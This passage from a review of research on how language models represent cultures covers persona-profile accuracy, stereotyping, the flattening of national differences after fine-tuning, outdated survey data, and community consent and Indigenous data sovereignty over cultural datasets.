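| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, but they also moved those models' predictions towards the answers of each person's group. Some of this is unavoidable, because if a model is told only that someone is a 45-year-old European with a degree, the best guess is close to the average for such people. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, these models' answers fitted the real groups better than the shuffled ones, so the models weren't just giving everybody moderate answers. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions also moved towards the group, but they got worse with a profile, so accuracy can't justify the shift.

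Conversations reduced the pull toward stereotypes, which also fell in three of the four models tested on 80 real conversations. Zhong and colleagues see this as a promising alternative to profiles. However, GPT-5.1's match was 0.539 after the conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, compared with 0.584 when it had no information at all. Its answers may have become less stereotyped partly because they became less accurate.

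Fine-tuning can make models understate differences between countries even more. *Aligned but Flattened* trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as people from those countries. It measured how much answers differed between countries, with 0 meaning that everyone answers alike. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of real respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" for every person they played.

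Deliberately including varied answers in the training data didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did leaving out the American and Australian answers. For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's match with real answers fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The researchers offer no remedy of their own but suggest trying distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned each model on answers from the five profiles it matched least well. This directs effort to people whom an overall average would overlook. But like CultureLLM, the method trains on a single answer per question, here the group's most common one, so it ignores disagreement within the group.

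Models can make people within a country seem too alike without exaggerating the differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results for 150 everyday situations. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey results did. Moving every answer towards a global average to prevent stereotyping would therefore make models understate the differences between societies even more.

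Filtering out stereotypes is also difficult, because a model must first detect them, and retrieval from the open web can bring in new ones. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested how well models detect stereotypes from the United States, the Netherlands and China. Prompts in languages other than English seemed to help models account for cultural context. Additional instruction tuning reduced false alarms, but more training data didn't steadily improve detection. A filter that works on American stereotypes in English therefore needs separate tests before anyone uses it on Dutch or Chinese ones.

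### Unwritten and outdated knowledge

People learn many customs by watching others, such as how long to refuse a second helping or when a silence has become rude. Hardly anyone writes these customs down. Shi and colleagues recommend that future collections include non-verbal cues, rituals and other material beyond text, some of which recordings can capture. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes Lauleo, a project that collected volunteers' recordings of spoken Hawaiian to improve speech-to-text software. Such software helps preserve what elders say, but a custom that nobody thinks to mention will be missing from the transcript too.

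Surveys and corpora also go out of date. Survey interviews in the United States ended in May 2017. Those in Myanmar ended in March 2020, less than a year before the military coup, and those in Ukraine ended in August 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion. A model fine-tuned on these answers may describe trust in the army or in neighbouring countries as it was before the coup or the invasion.

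According to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page, the survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the start of its interviews to December 2025, with most countries following during 2026. The new data will replace many old answers, but a fixed dataset starts to go out of date as soon as the interviews end. Daryani and colleagues also found that models tend to describe a country's values as they were several years earlier, which adds to the problem.

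CultureBank can show some changes because it keeps the years of the comments behind each record. Shi and colleagues found growing discussion of studying abroad, LGBTQ+ rights and technology. The years also help readers interpret the agreement score. Suppose five people wrote in 2010 that shoppers in a Chinese city pay in cash, and five wrote in 2020 that they pay by phone. If these comments end up in one cluster, the score is 0.5, which looks like disagreement even though the custom changed. A developer who reduces the record to a sentence without dates can no longer detect the change.

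### Consent and community control

Filling the gaps means collecting more data from people who may not want to contribute. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 64 percent of AI practitioners and 90 percent of the public opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted material without the holders' explicit consent. Agreeing to a platform's terms is weak evidence of consent, because many users don't realise what they have agreed to. Shi and colleagues aimed to comply with TikTok's and Reddit's terms and removed personal information, but they don't report asking the commenters for consent.

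Asking each commenter for permission would still not settle who may speak for a group. A person can consent to the use of a recipe, but a ceremony may belong to a whole community, which may have rules about who can describe it. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that such data should be subject to the laws of the people they concern, wherever the data are held. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) describes several versions of this idea, including principles adopted by First Nations in Canada and by Māori in New Zealand. The rights include consent, governance, privacy and a share of the benefits.

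Peter-Lucas Jones, chief executive of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that works on language technology, argues that Indigenous communities must keep control of their digital data. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites his position and warns that publishing language materials openly without a community's consent can backfire. In research on cultural corpora, by contrast, releasing the data for anyone to use usually counts as good conduct.

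Controlling access to data also has a disadvantage for the community. If Māori organisations withhold their recordings, models will still answer questions about Māori customs, using what outsiders have put on the web. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* reports that models already mistranslate moʻolelo (Hawaiian stories) and leave out the ʻokina, the letter for a glottal stop. The project worked with educators in Hawaiʻi to design tools for auditing AI systems, so that people who know the language can check the output without first handing over more data.

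Most countries have little say in how researchers represent them. Nwatu and colleagues could compare where datasets came from and whom they represented for 62 countries, and institutions abroad had produced most of the datasets for 39 of these. But local production doesn't guarantee fair treatment. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) criticises projects that promise to preserve a language or build a national model but depend on extractive work by data annotators, whose communities may benefit little.

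A community that changes its mind about sharing its data may be unable to withdraw it. A developer can delete a record from a retrieval collection, but once people have downloaded a model fine-tuned on that record, the developer can't change their copies.
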